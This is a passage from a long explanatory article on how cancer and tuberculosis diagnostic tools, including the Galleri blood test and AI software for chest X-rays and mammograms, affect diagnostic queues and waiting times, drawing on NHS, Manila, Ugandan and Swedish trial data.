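The English services that lowered the bowel test's cut-off have not reported how their patients with symptoms fared, but researchers have tried to measure this for a blood test for many cancers. They used public NHS data to compare waits in the regions that hosted a large trial of the blood test with waits elsewhere. During the trial's first year, patients in the host regions became more likely than patients elsewhere to wait beyond the national limit for a diagnosis. The reason is not obvious, because the blood test led to very few referrals that year and more than half of the people referred had cancer.

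### How the test works

The American company GRAIL sells the test, called Galleri, which looks for more than 50 types of cancer in one blood sample. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and in a person with cancer some of those fragments come from the tumour. DNA carries small chemical tags, called methyl groups, that help switch genes on and off. The pattern of these tags, known as *methylation*, differs between tissues and changes in cancer.

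The laboratory collects the loose fragments and sequences them to read their methylation. A classifier that GRAIL trained on samples from people with and without cancer then labels the pattern as cancer-like or not. If it is cancer-like, a further step predicts which organ or tissue the signal comes from, sometimes giving two possibilities.

Doctors need the predicted cancer site to know where to look, and it also determines which specialists get the extra work. To model hospital demand, *Impact of MCEDs on Endoscopy Demand* (Millar, 2025) matches each predicted site with a first procedure, such as a CT scan for the lung or pancreas, a gastroscopy for the stomach or oesophagus, or a colonoscopy for the bowel.

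### The trial and its referrals

The NHS-Galleri trial, which GRAIL funded, tested whether adding the test to usual care would reduce the number of cancers diagnosed late. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results. The organisers invited 1.5 million people in eight of England's 21 Cancer Alliances, the regional bodies that coordinate cancer care. Between August 2021 and July 2022, 142,250 people aged 50 to 78 joined and gave blood. The trial team split them at random into two equal groups, then tested one group's samples and stored the other's. Both groups gave blood again after one year and after two. Only people with a positive test heard their result, so almost no one else knew which group they were in.

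A trial nurse telephoned each person who tested positive and referred them directly to one of 56 hospital trusts, without going through a family doctor (Lowenhoff, Dolly and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical referral to the NHS following multi-cancer early detection test results*). They joined the same urgent suspected-cancer pathway that family doctors use for patients with worrying symptoms (*Experience of NHS diagnostic investigation*). The trial had no scanners or specialists of its own, which kept care in the two groups as similar as possible but meant that its referrals competed with everyone else's.

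Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, give the test's accuracy in each round.

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 70,325 | 64,498 | 62,323 |
| Positive tests | 722 | 518 | 561 |
| Cancers among them | 419 | 261 | 257 |
| PPV | 58.0% | 50.4% | 45.8% |
| Specificity | 99.56% | 99.60% | 99.50% |
| Sensitivity | 37.2% | 27.1% | 26.7% |

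About 6% of people sent to hospital on an ordinary urgent referral have cancer, according to NHS figures that the cancer researcher Nitzan Rosenfeld cites in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results*. Hospitals therefore investigate about 17 ordinary referrals for each cancer they find, compared with fewer than two people with a positive Galleri test.

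This is mostly due to the test's specificity. Only 1.6% of the people in the first round received a cancer diagnosis within a year of their test. If specificity had been 96%, as it was for the old model in the invented example, the test would have produced nearly 2,800 false alarms alongside the same 419 cancers, and the PPV would have been 13%.

The trade-off is low sensitivity. In the first round, doctors diagnosed cancer within twelve months in another 708 people who had tested negative. This count excludes tumours that went undetected for longer. Sensitivity and PPV both fell after the first round because, as in Dutch bowel screening, earlier tests had already found much of the disease.

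### The trial's main result

The test was accurate, but it did not lead to fewer late diagnoses. The trial's main measure was the rate of stage III and IV cancers, which have spread within a region of the body or to distant organs, among twelve types that cause most cancer deaths. The planners had expected the test to reduce this rate by about 20%. After three rounds, 706 people in the tested group and 688 in the control group had such a cancer. The rate in the tested group was 1.03 times the rate in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14).

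Within that total, though, the tested group had fewer stage IV cancers than the control group (341 to 394) and more stage III cancers (360 to 287). Sasieni and colleagues suggest that the test may have caught some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV first. Emergency diagnoses, which tend to go with poorer survival, also fell from 286 to 225. Longer follow-up is needed to find out whether any of this saves lives.

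### Waits in the regions that took part

The NHS aims to diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days of an urgent referral. *Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (2026), by Mann, Nascimento de Lima and their colleagues at the research institute RAND, examines how often hospitals missed this limit in the eight regions that hosted the trial and in the 13 that did not. It covers 1,875,236 referrals from April 2021, six months before the trial's effects could begin, to September 2024. The referrals were for suspected lung, head and neck, and upper digestive tract cancers, which had no routine screening.

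Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in waits in the other regions from the change in the host regions, so anything affecting both groups equally cancels out. It isolates the trial's effect only if waits in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the trial.

In the host regions, the share of patients waiting more than 28 days rose from 28.6% in the six months before the trial to 29.6% in the six months after it began. Elsewhere it fell from 28.9% to 26.3%. After adjustment, the difference between these changes was 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.0). It was 4.8 points in the next six months (1.9 to 7.7) and was no longer statistically significant after the first year. Mann and colleagues published a response to comments on the paper on September 29, 2026, a week after the trial's results appeared.

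An earlier analysis by the same team, from 2024, covered every type of suspected cancer. It found no significant change for all cancers together, or for suspected breast, skin and lower bowel cancers, which make up most referrals. For the remaining types, the difference was 3.4 points in the first six months and 3.7 in the second. The team estimated that about 17,300 additional referrals in the host regions exceeded the limit during the year.

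The two analyses agree on the size of the effect, but they are not independent because they use much of the same data. The 2024 analysis also gave results for each type of cancer, and the three types in the later paper were among those with the largest increases. The trial's protocol had identified these three in advance, which was a good reason to choose them, but the team already had a fair idea of what they would show.

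### Whether positive tests caused the delays

The simplest explanation for the longer waits is that patients share a queue. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji points out that people with positive tests need the same CT scans, lung specialists and biopsies as other patients, and worries that diagnostic AI could lengthen waits in the same way.

But the first round produced only 722 positive tests, which is about 13 per hospital trust, or roughly one a month at each. The estimate of 17,300 delayed referrals would mean 24 delays for each positive test. Even if everyone with a positive test had waited more than 28 days, they would have made up only 4% of the delayed referrals.

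One extra patient at a full clinic can delay many others, which might close part of this gap. Suppose a clinic sees ten people a day and has no free appointments. If one more person joins the queue, everyone behind them waits a tenth of a day longer until the clinic has a spare appointment. In the host regions, about 71% of patients had an answer within 28 days, or roughly 2.5% of patients for each day. A delay of a tenth of a day would therefore push about 0.25% of patients past the limit, which is one person every 40 days at this clinic. The clinic's size makes no difference, because a larger clinic has more patients behind the extra person but delays each of them less.

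If the positive tests were spread evenly over the year, each would have had about six months on average to delay other patients, and would have pushed four or five of them past the limit. That makes about 3,300 delayed referrals, a fifth of the estimated 17,300. To account for the full estimate, each positive test would have had to take up about five times as much clinic time as an ordinary referral.

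This is possible. Most ordinary referrals end when a first test rules out cancer, while more than half of the people with positive Galleri tests had cancer and needed biopsies and further scans. Some had two predicted sites and might need to go through two pathways. Hospitals also work towards the 28-day limit, so many patients may get their answer just before it, when even a small delay could push them past it. But the calculation also requires that clinics had no free slots for a whole year, and any free slots would have stopped the delays from spreading. Under the waiting-line formula from the first section, small increases in demand also lengthen waits sharply only when clinics are already extremely close to full.

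### Publicity, staff and the pandemic

Referrals also rose by far more than the positive tests can explain. Mann and colleagues found that, in the first six months, referrals for the three types of cancer alone rose by 23.8 more per 100,000 people in the host regions than in the others. If the host regions had about 20 million inhabitants, this would be nearly 5,000 additional referrals, while the test produced perhaps 400 positives in that time for all types of cancer. The confidence interval is very wide, from 0.9 to 46.8, so the true increase could be much smaller. But if the central estimate is anywhere near right, most of the additional patients were not referred because of a positive test.

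The trial's publicity may have led to some of the extra referrals. The organisers sent invitations to 1.5 million people, most of whom did not join, and local news covered the trial. A letter about cancer could easily prompt someone to see a doctor about a cough that had lasted for months. If fewer than one in a hundred of the people invited in the first six months saw a doctor for this reason and were referred, that would explain the whole increase. The trial team also encouraged everyone who joined to see their doctor about new symptoms. No one has measured how many referrals began this way, though researchers could have surveyed newly referred patients to find out.

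Delays that began this way would still be a form of crowding out, but they would have been caused by the launch of a screening trial, and a less accurate test with the same invitations would have had much the same effect. Some of the people who went to their doctors because of the letters would also have had cancer, so the extra referrals may have had benefits that a count of delays doesn't include.

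The trial could also have slowed diagnosis by taking up staff time, though probably not by much. A private company took the blood samples in mobile clinics, and the trial's own nurses gave people their results. But the nurses could not see patients' medical records, so hospital staff had to look up information that a family doctor's referral would normally include. Lowenhoff and colleagues report that some specialists declined referrals by mistake because they had not heard of the trial. In the first year, problems were about three times as common at trusts where the nurses referred people straight to specialists as at trusts where a local coordinator sorted the referrals first. A typical trust had one positive test a month, though, so the extra work seems unlikely to have delayed hundreds of other patients there.

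The trial may not have caused the delays. The organisers chose host regions for their ethnic diversity, deprivation, and high rates of late diagnosis and death from cancer. Hospitals in such places may have coped less well with the winter of 2021 to 2022, when Covid was still keeping many staff off work. According to Ranji, the researchers adjusted for staffing and bed capacity, but no adjustment can account for every difference between the regions that winter.

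The raw figures make this a serious concern. Waits in the host regions rose by only one percentage point, and most of the difference comes from the 2.6-point improvement elsewhere. Blaming the trial therefore assumes that the host regions would otherwise have improved by about as much. The NHS formally adopted the 28-day standard in October 2021, the month the researchers treat as the start of the trial's effects, and some regions may have responded to it faster. Only six months of earlier data exist for checking whether the two groups had been moving in parallel. There are also only 21 regions, so a bad winter in two or three of them could shift the result, however many referrals each handled.

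The trial probably added to waits, because referrals and delays rose together where and when one would expect. The positive tests themselves probably account for a minority of the delays, and differences between the regions could account for much of the rest.

Whether the delays were worth it also depends on which explanation is right. If each positive test had replaced one ordinary urgent referral, 722 appointments would have found 419 cancers instead of about 43. But if the positive tests caused all 17,300 delays, and 6% of the delayed patients had cancer, then about 1,000 people with cancer waited longer so that the test could find 419. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the people who waited still got a diagnosis, and some of the 419 would soon have got one without the test.

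### Why the difference faded

The 2024 analysis suggested that hospitals had gradually expanded to meet the new demand. If so, the harm lasted about a year, whereas shortages of colonoscopists have held back bowel screening programmes for a decade. In that case, a health service could avoid much of the harm by introducing a blood test like Galleri gradually and adding scans and appointments beforehand.

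The timing fits other explanations just as well. The effect faded soon after the organisers stopped recruiting in July 2022, as one would expect if the invitations had been prompting people to see their doctors. The pandemic's effect on staffing was also easing. Positive tests fell only from 722 in the first round to 518 in the second and 561 in the third. If they had been the main cause and capacity had stayed the same, most of the difference should have remained.

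Hospitals may also have become better at dealing with the referrals. According to Patient Care Online (2026), GRAIL said that people with positive tests seemed to get a diagnosis or an all-clear faster as doctors gained experience. The share of trusts with a local coordinator rose from 65% at the end of the first year to 71% at the end of the second. Both changes would let the same specialists handle more referrals, though the gain would be small with so few patients.

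It is also too early to say that the effect disappeared. In the 2024 analysis, the estimated difference was 2.3 points in the first half of the second year and 1.5 points in the second half. Both confidence intervals included zero, but they also included differences as large as those in the first year.

### How shared clinics can bias a trial

A randomised trial measures a test's benefit by comparing people who get it with people who do not. This works only if testing one group leaves the other unaffected. If people who test positive fill the clinics, people in the control group who develop symptoms also wait longer, and some may have more advanced cancer by the time they are diagnosed. The trial then overstates the test's benefit because the test has harmed the control group.

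The harm partly cancels out when the tested and control groups are compared, because both use the same clinics. Even in the tested group, positive tests led to only 26% of cancer diagnoses. Doctors found most of the rest after people developed symptoms, and those patients faced the same delays as patients in the control group. A trial can therefore miss harm from waits that lengthen equally for both groups and for people outside the trial.

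Mann and colleagues judge that the delays are unlikely to have materially changed how to interpret the trial's main findings. The direction of the bias supports their judgment, because harm to the control group would have made the test look more effective, and the test still did not reduce late-stage cancers.

The effect would also have been small, even in an extreme case. The control group had 1,298 cancers of the twelve main types over a little more than three years, so about 400 in the first year. Suppose the trial had pushed an extra 4.8% of those patients, about 19 people, past the 28-day limit, and the delay had moved all of them from an early stage to a late one but nobody in the tested group. Without that harm, the control group would have had 669 late-stage cancers instead of 688, and the ratio would have been 1.06 instead of 1.03. In reality, few cancers would change stage because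 of a few weeks' delay.

Delays might also have made the test look less effective, by holding up people with positive results until their cancers had reached stage III. Neal and colleagues could not reliably compare times to diagnosis, because the trial did not systematically record when each person's investigations ended. But the tested group also had more stage I and II cancers than the control group, 647 to 559, which suggests that the test was mostly leading to earlier diagnoses.

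Crowding out also does not explain the fall in stage IV cancers. If harm to the control group had caused the fall, it should have been largest in the first round, when the difference in waits was significant. Instead, the fall was 9% in the first round, 22% in the second and 26% in the third.

The bias could matter more when a government uses a trial to decide on a national programme. In the trial, about 70,000 people had the test in the first round and fewer in the next two, and those who tested positive joined queues made up almost entirely of other patients. If ten million people had the test, about 100,000 would test positive in the first year at the trial's rate. That would add nearly 4% to the roughly 2.7 million urgent suspected-cancer referrals England handles each year, and these patients would need more follow-up than most. They would delay one another as well as everyone else,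 so the benefit could be smaller than in the trial. The rate of 24 delays per positive test could not hold on that scale, because it would delay nearly every urgent referral in the country.

Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, warns that a national programme would divert scans and biopsies away from patients with symptoms. He partly blames a high burden of false positives, but the trial's figures don't really support that. Only 303 of the first 70,325 tests were false alarms, a lower rate than those Neal and colleagues cite for single-cancer screening tests. His concern about capacity doesn't depend on false positives, because people who have cancer need more of the specialists' time than people with false alarms.

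Mann and colleagues recommend that future trials of this kind consider monitoring their effects on other patients. The best way would be to introduce the test in one region at a time, in random order, and record waits for everyone who uses the same clinics. Researchers could then compare regions that had started testing with regions that had not. They would not have to assume that, without the test, waits in regions chosen for their high cancer death rates would have changed in the same way as waits in the rest of the country.

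## Chest X-ray software: faster flags and the tests that follow them

The blood test trial in England added new people to the queue for CT scans. Software that scores chest X-rays can do the same, but hospitals also use it to reorder patients who are already waiting. A large English trial tested this for suspected lung cancer and found neither benefit nor harm. Tuberculosis programmes use the same kind of software to decide whom to refer for laboratory tests, and some of them set its threshold according to how many tests they can run.

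### The English trial

A chest X-ray is often the first test for someone whose family doctor suspects lung cancer. The patient usually goes home before a radiologist or specially trained radiographer reports on the image. If the report raises suspicion, the patient needs a CT scan, which shows the lungs in much more detail, then a visit to a specialist clinic and often a biopsy.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the LungIMPACT trial, led by David Baldwin, a lung specialist in Nottingham. From July 2023 to December 2024, five NHS trusts ran a commercial program called qXR on chest X-rays that family doctors had requested for adults. The team randomised whole days to even out differences in staffing. On about half of the days, the program sent an alert for each X-ray that looked abnormal,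 so that staff could report it first. On the other days it sent none. Staff could see the program's marks on the images every day, so the trial tested only the effect of prioritisation.

The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays and 558 people with lung cancer.

| Median time from X-ray | Days without alerts | Days with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan, all scans | 53 days | 53 days |
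| To a CT scan, if within two weeks | 8 days | 8 days |
| To an urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

(The 53 days cover every later CT scan, whatever the reason for it, which is why they exceed the time to diagnosis.)

On days with alerts, reports came 13 hours sooner, but chance could explain all the differences in later steps. Cancers were also not at an earlier stage on those days. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals installing such software for these patients should not include prioritisation.

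The trial could have missed a small benefit, because the 95% confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer. But 13 hours is only about 1% of 46 days, so there was little reason to expect a large benefit unless the alerts also sped up something else.

### Why a faster report did not lead to a faster diagnosis

Even if staff had reported every flagged X-ray instantly, they would have saved patients only about two days. After the report, somebody has to contact the patient and book a scan. In April 2025, the median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days. Patients then wait again for the clinic, the biopsy and the meeting at which specialists discuss their case.

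If each of these queues takes people in order of arrival, a patient who joins the first one 13 hours early will at best stay 13 hours ahead. Fixed sessions can remove even that lead for most patients. If the specialists meet once a week, for example, a 13-hour head start would get only about one patient in 13 into an earlier meeting.

Under national guidance, patients with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. In the whole trial, only 172 people had a same-day scan, 88 on days with alerts and 84 on days without. In UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, Nick Woznitza, the principal investigator, attributes the result to a bottleneck in "everything that happens next" rather than in the reporting of X-rays.

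The developer, Qure.ai, had hoped for more. When the trial began, it wrote in *Accelerating lung cancer diagnosis through LungIMPACT trial* (2023) that immediate reporting might let patients with suspected cancer have a CT scan the same day. This hope was reasonable, because an earlier trial had achieved something close to it without AI. In that trial, described in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), radiographers reported X-rays immediately and could send patients straight for a same-day scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Only 49 people in the trial had lung cancer, so chance may have inflated the gain. Still, faster reports alone can't have saved a month, and the direct route to a scan is the most likely reason for much of the saving.

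LungIMPACT did not require hospitals to review flagged X-rays before patients left. Woznitza and colleagues argue that such a requirement would have tested a new way of organising care rather than AI prioritisation. They suggest that hospitals could now try this approach, with a person checking each flag immediately and a set of follow-up tests for patients whose flags are confirmed.

Radiology departments would have to find capacity for those patients' scans. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, interviewed staff at the trial's hospitals. One radiologist asked of same-day scanning, "if we're doing those now, what are we not doing?" Another hospital had offered same-day CT before the trial because it had plenty of reporting radiographers, and staff there saw little for the alerts to improve.

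### Changing a queue's order or its length

The radiologist's question has a fairly exact answer in the simple one-specialist queue from the first section. As before, ρ is utilisation. Suppose that flagged patients make up a share *f* of arrivals, always go next, and take as long to examine as anyone else. Compared with seeing people in order of arrival, the average wait is multiplied by

(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − *f*ρ) for flagged patients, and

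1 ÷ (1 − *f*ρ) for everyone else.

At 90% utilisation, if one patient in five is flagged, flagged patients wait 12% as long as before and the others wait 22% longer, so the average wait is unchanged. If flags instead add 5% more patients to the same queue, utilisation rises to 94.5% and the average wait nearly doubles.

Reordering is therefore worthwhile when the flagged patients have more to lose by waiting, and it delays the others only slightly when few patients are flagged. If a model flagged three patients in five, the rest would wait more than twice as long. In LungIMPACT, the program marked an opacity, a pale patch with many possible causes, on at least 19,000 X-rays, or about one in five. That is 34 marks for each person with lung cancer. Staff told the trial team they could dismiss most false marks quickly, so these marks probably did little harm.

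The alerts may also have produced some of the 13-hour difference by lengthening waits in the comparison group. The same staff reported X-rays from days with and without alerts, so a flagged X-ray could go ahead of one left over from a day without alerts. The trial doesn't show how often this happened.

Alerts meant only to reorder the queue of X-rays can also lengthen the queue for CT scans. Stavropoulou and colleagues interviewed staff, some of whom worried that the program's false alarms would lead to more CT scans. Radiographers tended to go along with a flag even when they suspected it was wrong, because they would be responsible for a missed cancer. The trial gives only weak evidence of extra scans. On days with alerts, 3.4% of patients had a CT scan within two weeks, compared with 3.0% on other days, but the number of urgent cancer referrals was no higher. The comparison can't show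 whether the program's marks led to more scans, since staff saw them on all days.

Governments and companies now promote this software mainly as a second check, which is more likely to lengthen queues. Every NHS trust in England should be using it this way by 2029, according to the news site Good News For The UK (2026), in *Government invests £20m to roll out AI for NHS chest X-ray analysis*. The Department of Health and Social Care had announced AI funding in June, in *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026), three months after LungIMPACT found no faster diagnosis from prioritisation.

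A second check could still catch cancers that people miss. In LungIMPACT, 53 of the 558 people with lung cancer had an X-ray that the program marked as abnormal and the human report called normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when the program and the report both found something abnormal. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) describes a multinational study in which AI analysis of nearly 500,000 routine X-rays found 209 undiagnosed cancers.

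A second check would also require more scans. Reviewers in LungIMPACT re-examined 26,505 X-rays on which the program and the report disagreed, and found nothing that needed action in 81% of them. England takes more than 7 million chest X-rays a year. At the rate in the multinational study, a second check would find about 2,900 more cancers among them. If it also led to one unnecessary CT scan for every 100 X-rays, it would add 70,000 scans to the same queue as patients whose first X-ray had already raised suspicion. Whether the rollout speeds up diagnosis therefore depends partly on how many scanners and radiologists are added.

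### Tuberculosis: counting the tests first

Tuberculosis programmes have to control the queue for laboratory tests from the start. They X-ray thousands of people, many of whom feel well, and software gives each image a score. Anyone who scores above the threshold gives a sputum sample for a laboratory test, usually Xpert, which detects the bacterium's DNA. The X-ray and the score are cheap compared with the Xpert test, and each Xpert machine can run only a few samples at a time.

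The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended such software since 2021 as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that six products had met WHO's standards by June 2025. WHO does not set one threshold for all of them because a threshold chosen in one place may not suit another, as with the sepsis model. For example, WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* says that HIV can make tuberculosis harder to see on an X-ray and that old scars can cause the software to misread the image.

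The guide calls for each programme to run a study in which everyone has both an X-ray and a laboratory test, whatever score the software gives. An online tool then shows how many cases each threshold would miss and what the follow-up tests would cost, so the programme can pick a threshold it can afford. The study itself is expensive. If the programme expects a sensitivity of 90%, the study needs about 6,900 people where 2% have tuberculosis and 27,600 where 0.5% do.

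*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how Médecins Sans Frontières set the threshold for its X-ray truck in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. The truck could screen up to 87 people a day and the laboratory could take 30 samples from them, so the software could refer at most 35%. Radiologists had already been referring about the same share. The team ran the software on 641 earlier X-rays, ranked the scores from highest to lowest and counted down to the top 35% of people, which gave a threshold of 27.

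They began with a slightly lower threshold, 25, to catch more cases. Within two weeks the software was referring 37.5% of people, more than the laboratory could handle, so they raised the threshold to 28, bought two more Xpert machines and hired technicians. Many people in Tondo move around for work, and staff feared that delays would mean losing patients who left before their results came back.

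In July 2023 the team raised the threshold again, to 32, although referrals were already within the limit. In their records, very few people scoring between 28 and 32 had tuberculosis. Over the following months, the truck screened about 1,500 people a month, up from about 1,100, with only slightly more laboratory tests. Confirmed cases rose from about 50 a month to about 65. Other things were changing at the same time, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the threshold. But a programme that tests fewer low scorers can use those tests for people it had not yet screened, much as Aragón could find more bowel cancers by screening everyone at a higher cut-off.

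### Tests saved and cases missed

*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent evaluation, which screened 52,835 people in Uganda with an earlier version of the program used in LungIMPACT. The researchers began at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because they had tests to spare for research, they lowered the threshold to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 four months later.

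At a threshold score of 0.5, the programme would have referred 5.4% of people for testing, with an estimated sensitivity of 79.1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would have raised sensitivity to 89.9%, but the programme would have referred 16.9% of people and needed about three times as many tests. These estimates assume that one in 1,000 people scoring below 0.1 had tuberculosis, since the team did not test them. If the true figure was three in 1,000, sensitivity was only 65.6% at a threshold of 0.5 and 74.5% at 0.1.

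The recorded test results from both places show what stricter thresholds would have saved. The two programs use different scales, so their scores aren't comparable.

| Change in threshold | Tests saved | Cases missed | Tests saved per case missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manila, from 28 to 32 | 402 of 2,218 | 7 of 340 (2%) | 57 |
| Manila, from 28 to 40 | 963 | 26 (8%) | 37 |
| Manila, from 28 to 60 | 1,579 | 88 (26%) | 18 |
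| Uganda, from 0.1 to 0.2 | 2,166 of 7,219 | 17 of 382 (4%) | 127 |
| Uganda, from 0.1 to 0.5 | 4,587 | 55 (14%) | 83 |
| Uganda, from 0.1 to 0.9 | 6,069 | 110 (29%) | 55 |

The Manila team rejected the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 because it would have missed a quarter of the cases. The manufacturer's threshold looks easier to defend in Uganda, where the people it would have excluded were much less likely to have tuberculosis. This was partly because the disease was rarer among those screened, at about 0.7% compared with 4.3% in Manila.

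A laboratory short of tests could find fewer cases with a lower, more sensitive threshold. In Uganda, about 2,630 of the tests were on people who scored 0.5 or more, and those tests found 327 cases. If the laboratory could have run only about 2,630 tests and the threshold had been 0.1, testing samples in order of arrival would have found about 139 cases. The other cases would have been left waiting, and in a place like Tondo some of those patients would have moved away. The Ugandan laboratory had enough tests, so this did not happen there.

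A tuberculosis screening test can meet WHO's accuracy targets and still cause this kind of overload. WHO (2025) updated the targets, and Sung and colleagues give the minimum for a high-sensitivity test as 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity. A product that only just met this minimum would refer about 40% of the people without tuberculosis. Manila's laboratory, with its limit of 35%, could not have kept up.

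Software updates can also change the workload even if the threshold stays the same. Training slides from the Stop TB Partnership, an international organisation that supports these programmes, compare two versions of one product. At a threshold score of 50, the older version had a sensitivity of 97% and saved 30% of Xpert tests, while the newer one had a sensitivity of 90% and saved 52%. A programme that kept its threshold through the update would have cut its laboratory work by almost a third and missed more than three times as many cases. The comparison is a good argument against "set and forget", which the slides list among the ways of choosing a threshold.

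### Getting more from the same tests

Sung and colleagues tried different score thresholds for different groups. They reasoned that when tests are limited, the lowest-scoring person tested in each group should have about the same chance of having tuberculosis (the section on thresholds derives the general rule). They chose a chance of 2%, or 50 tests for each case found. Men under 40 reached it at a score of 0.47, but women of 40 and over reached it only at 0.89, because women had tuberculosis less often and older people had more lung abnormalities of other kinds.

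At the same specificity, these separate thresholds raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9%. The gain is small and only just statistically significant, and it was not significant with thresholds set at a 1% chance. But age and sex are very easy to record, so a programme that can't buy more tests may still find separate thresholds worthwhile. A single threshold is not obviously fairer, because it uses more tests on people who are less likely to be ill, although some people may object that separate thresholds would deny an older woman a test that a young man with a lower score would get.

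Laboratories can also check more people with the same number of tests. In 2026, WHO's *Near point-of-care tests, tongue swabs, and sputum pooling for TB* announced a recommendation for pooling, in which a laboratory mixes samples from several people, tests the mixture, and retests the samples one by one only if it is positive. Pooling saves the most tests when few samples are positive, as among people with low scores. Of the Ugandans who scored between 0.1 and 0.5, about 1.2% tested positive. In pools of four, about 95% of the mixtures would be negative, and the laboratory could check all 4,587 people with roughly 1,360 tests.

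With pooling, finding a case in this group would take about 25 tests instead of 83, if mixing hid no weak positives. It probably would hide some, because it dilutes each sample. Even so, a programme that had raised its threshold because it lacked tests could use pooling to lower the threshold again without lengthening the laboratory queue.

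## Breast screening: whether AI adds to or relieves the specialists' work

Using AI as a second check on chest X-rays adds to radiologists' work, because one person normally reports each image. Most European breast screening programmes already have two people read every mammogram, so AI can reduce the work. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and hardly any more healthy women had to come back for tests. In British studies that used AI differently, it saved nearly as many readings but sent many more cases to senior readers.

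### Reading, arbitration and recall

In a programme with *double reading*, two radiologists or other trained readers each decide whether a mammogram looks suspicious. The second reading takes a lot of work and finds few additional cancers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the second reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 second readings.

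If the readers disagree, the case goes to *arbitration* (called a consensus meeting in many countries), where specialists look again and make the final decision. Some centres arbitrate only disagreements, while others arbitrate every suspected cancer. Women whose mammograms still look suspicious are then *recalled* to an assessment clinic for more X-rays, an ultrasound scan and sometimes a biopsy.

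Readings, arbitrations and clinic visits take very different amounts of time, and different people may do them. A reading takes about a minute. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, assume that an arbitration takes about five times as long. A clinic visit with a biopsy takes far longer than either.

AI can be used in this process for *triage*, where its score decides whether one or two people read a mammogram. It can also replace the second reader, so that one person and the software each assess the mammogram. The third option, and the only one that does not replace any human reading, is to keep both readers and add AI as an extra one to catch cancers they missed.

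### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI mainly for triage. Sixteen radiologists in Malmö read mammograms from 105,934 women screened at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman's images to standard double reading or to reading with a commercial program, Transpara, which scores mammograms from 1 to 10.

In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which were 7% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the program could mark suspicious spots on the image. It flagged about the top 1% as "extra high risk", and radiologists were to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

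*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) also reports the interval cancers that appeared over the following two years.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
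|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| PPV of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main measure was the interval cancer rate, because having only one reader for most mammograms could have meant more missed cancers. The team had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for less work. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which ruled out an increase of that size. The difference could be due to chance, so the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

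The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers, or almost one cancer per additional recall, compared with one case per 32 additional referrals in the invented example. The 83 is a net figure, since the radiologists using AI probably skipped some recalls that their colleagues would have made and added others. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true increase in recalls could be as high as 17%. But specialists at the clinic saw almost the same number of healthy women as before.

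Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour. At that speed, the 48,444 readings saved would take one radiologist about 970 hours, or six months. If each of the 83 additional recalls took a radiologist three hours, they would use up a quarter of the time saved. Radiologists in Malmö could easily spend saved reading time on recalls because the same unit read the mammograms and assessed the recalled women.

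Jessie Gommers, the interval-cancer paper's lead author, said the freed time might shorten patients' waits (AJMC, 2026). That is plausible, but waiting times were not among the trial's outcomes.

### How the trial kept recalls down

The program was good at identifying mammograms that hardly needed a second look. Lång and colleagues give a breakdown for about the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

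| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
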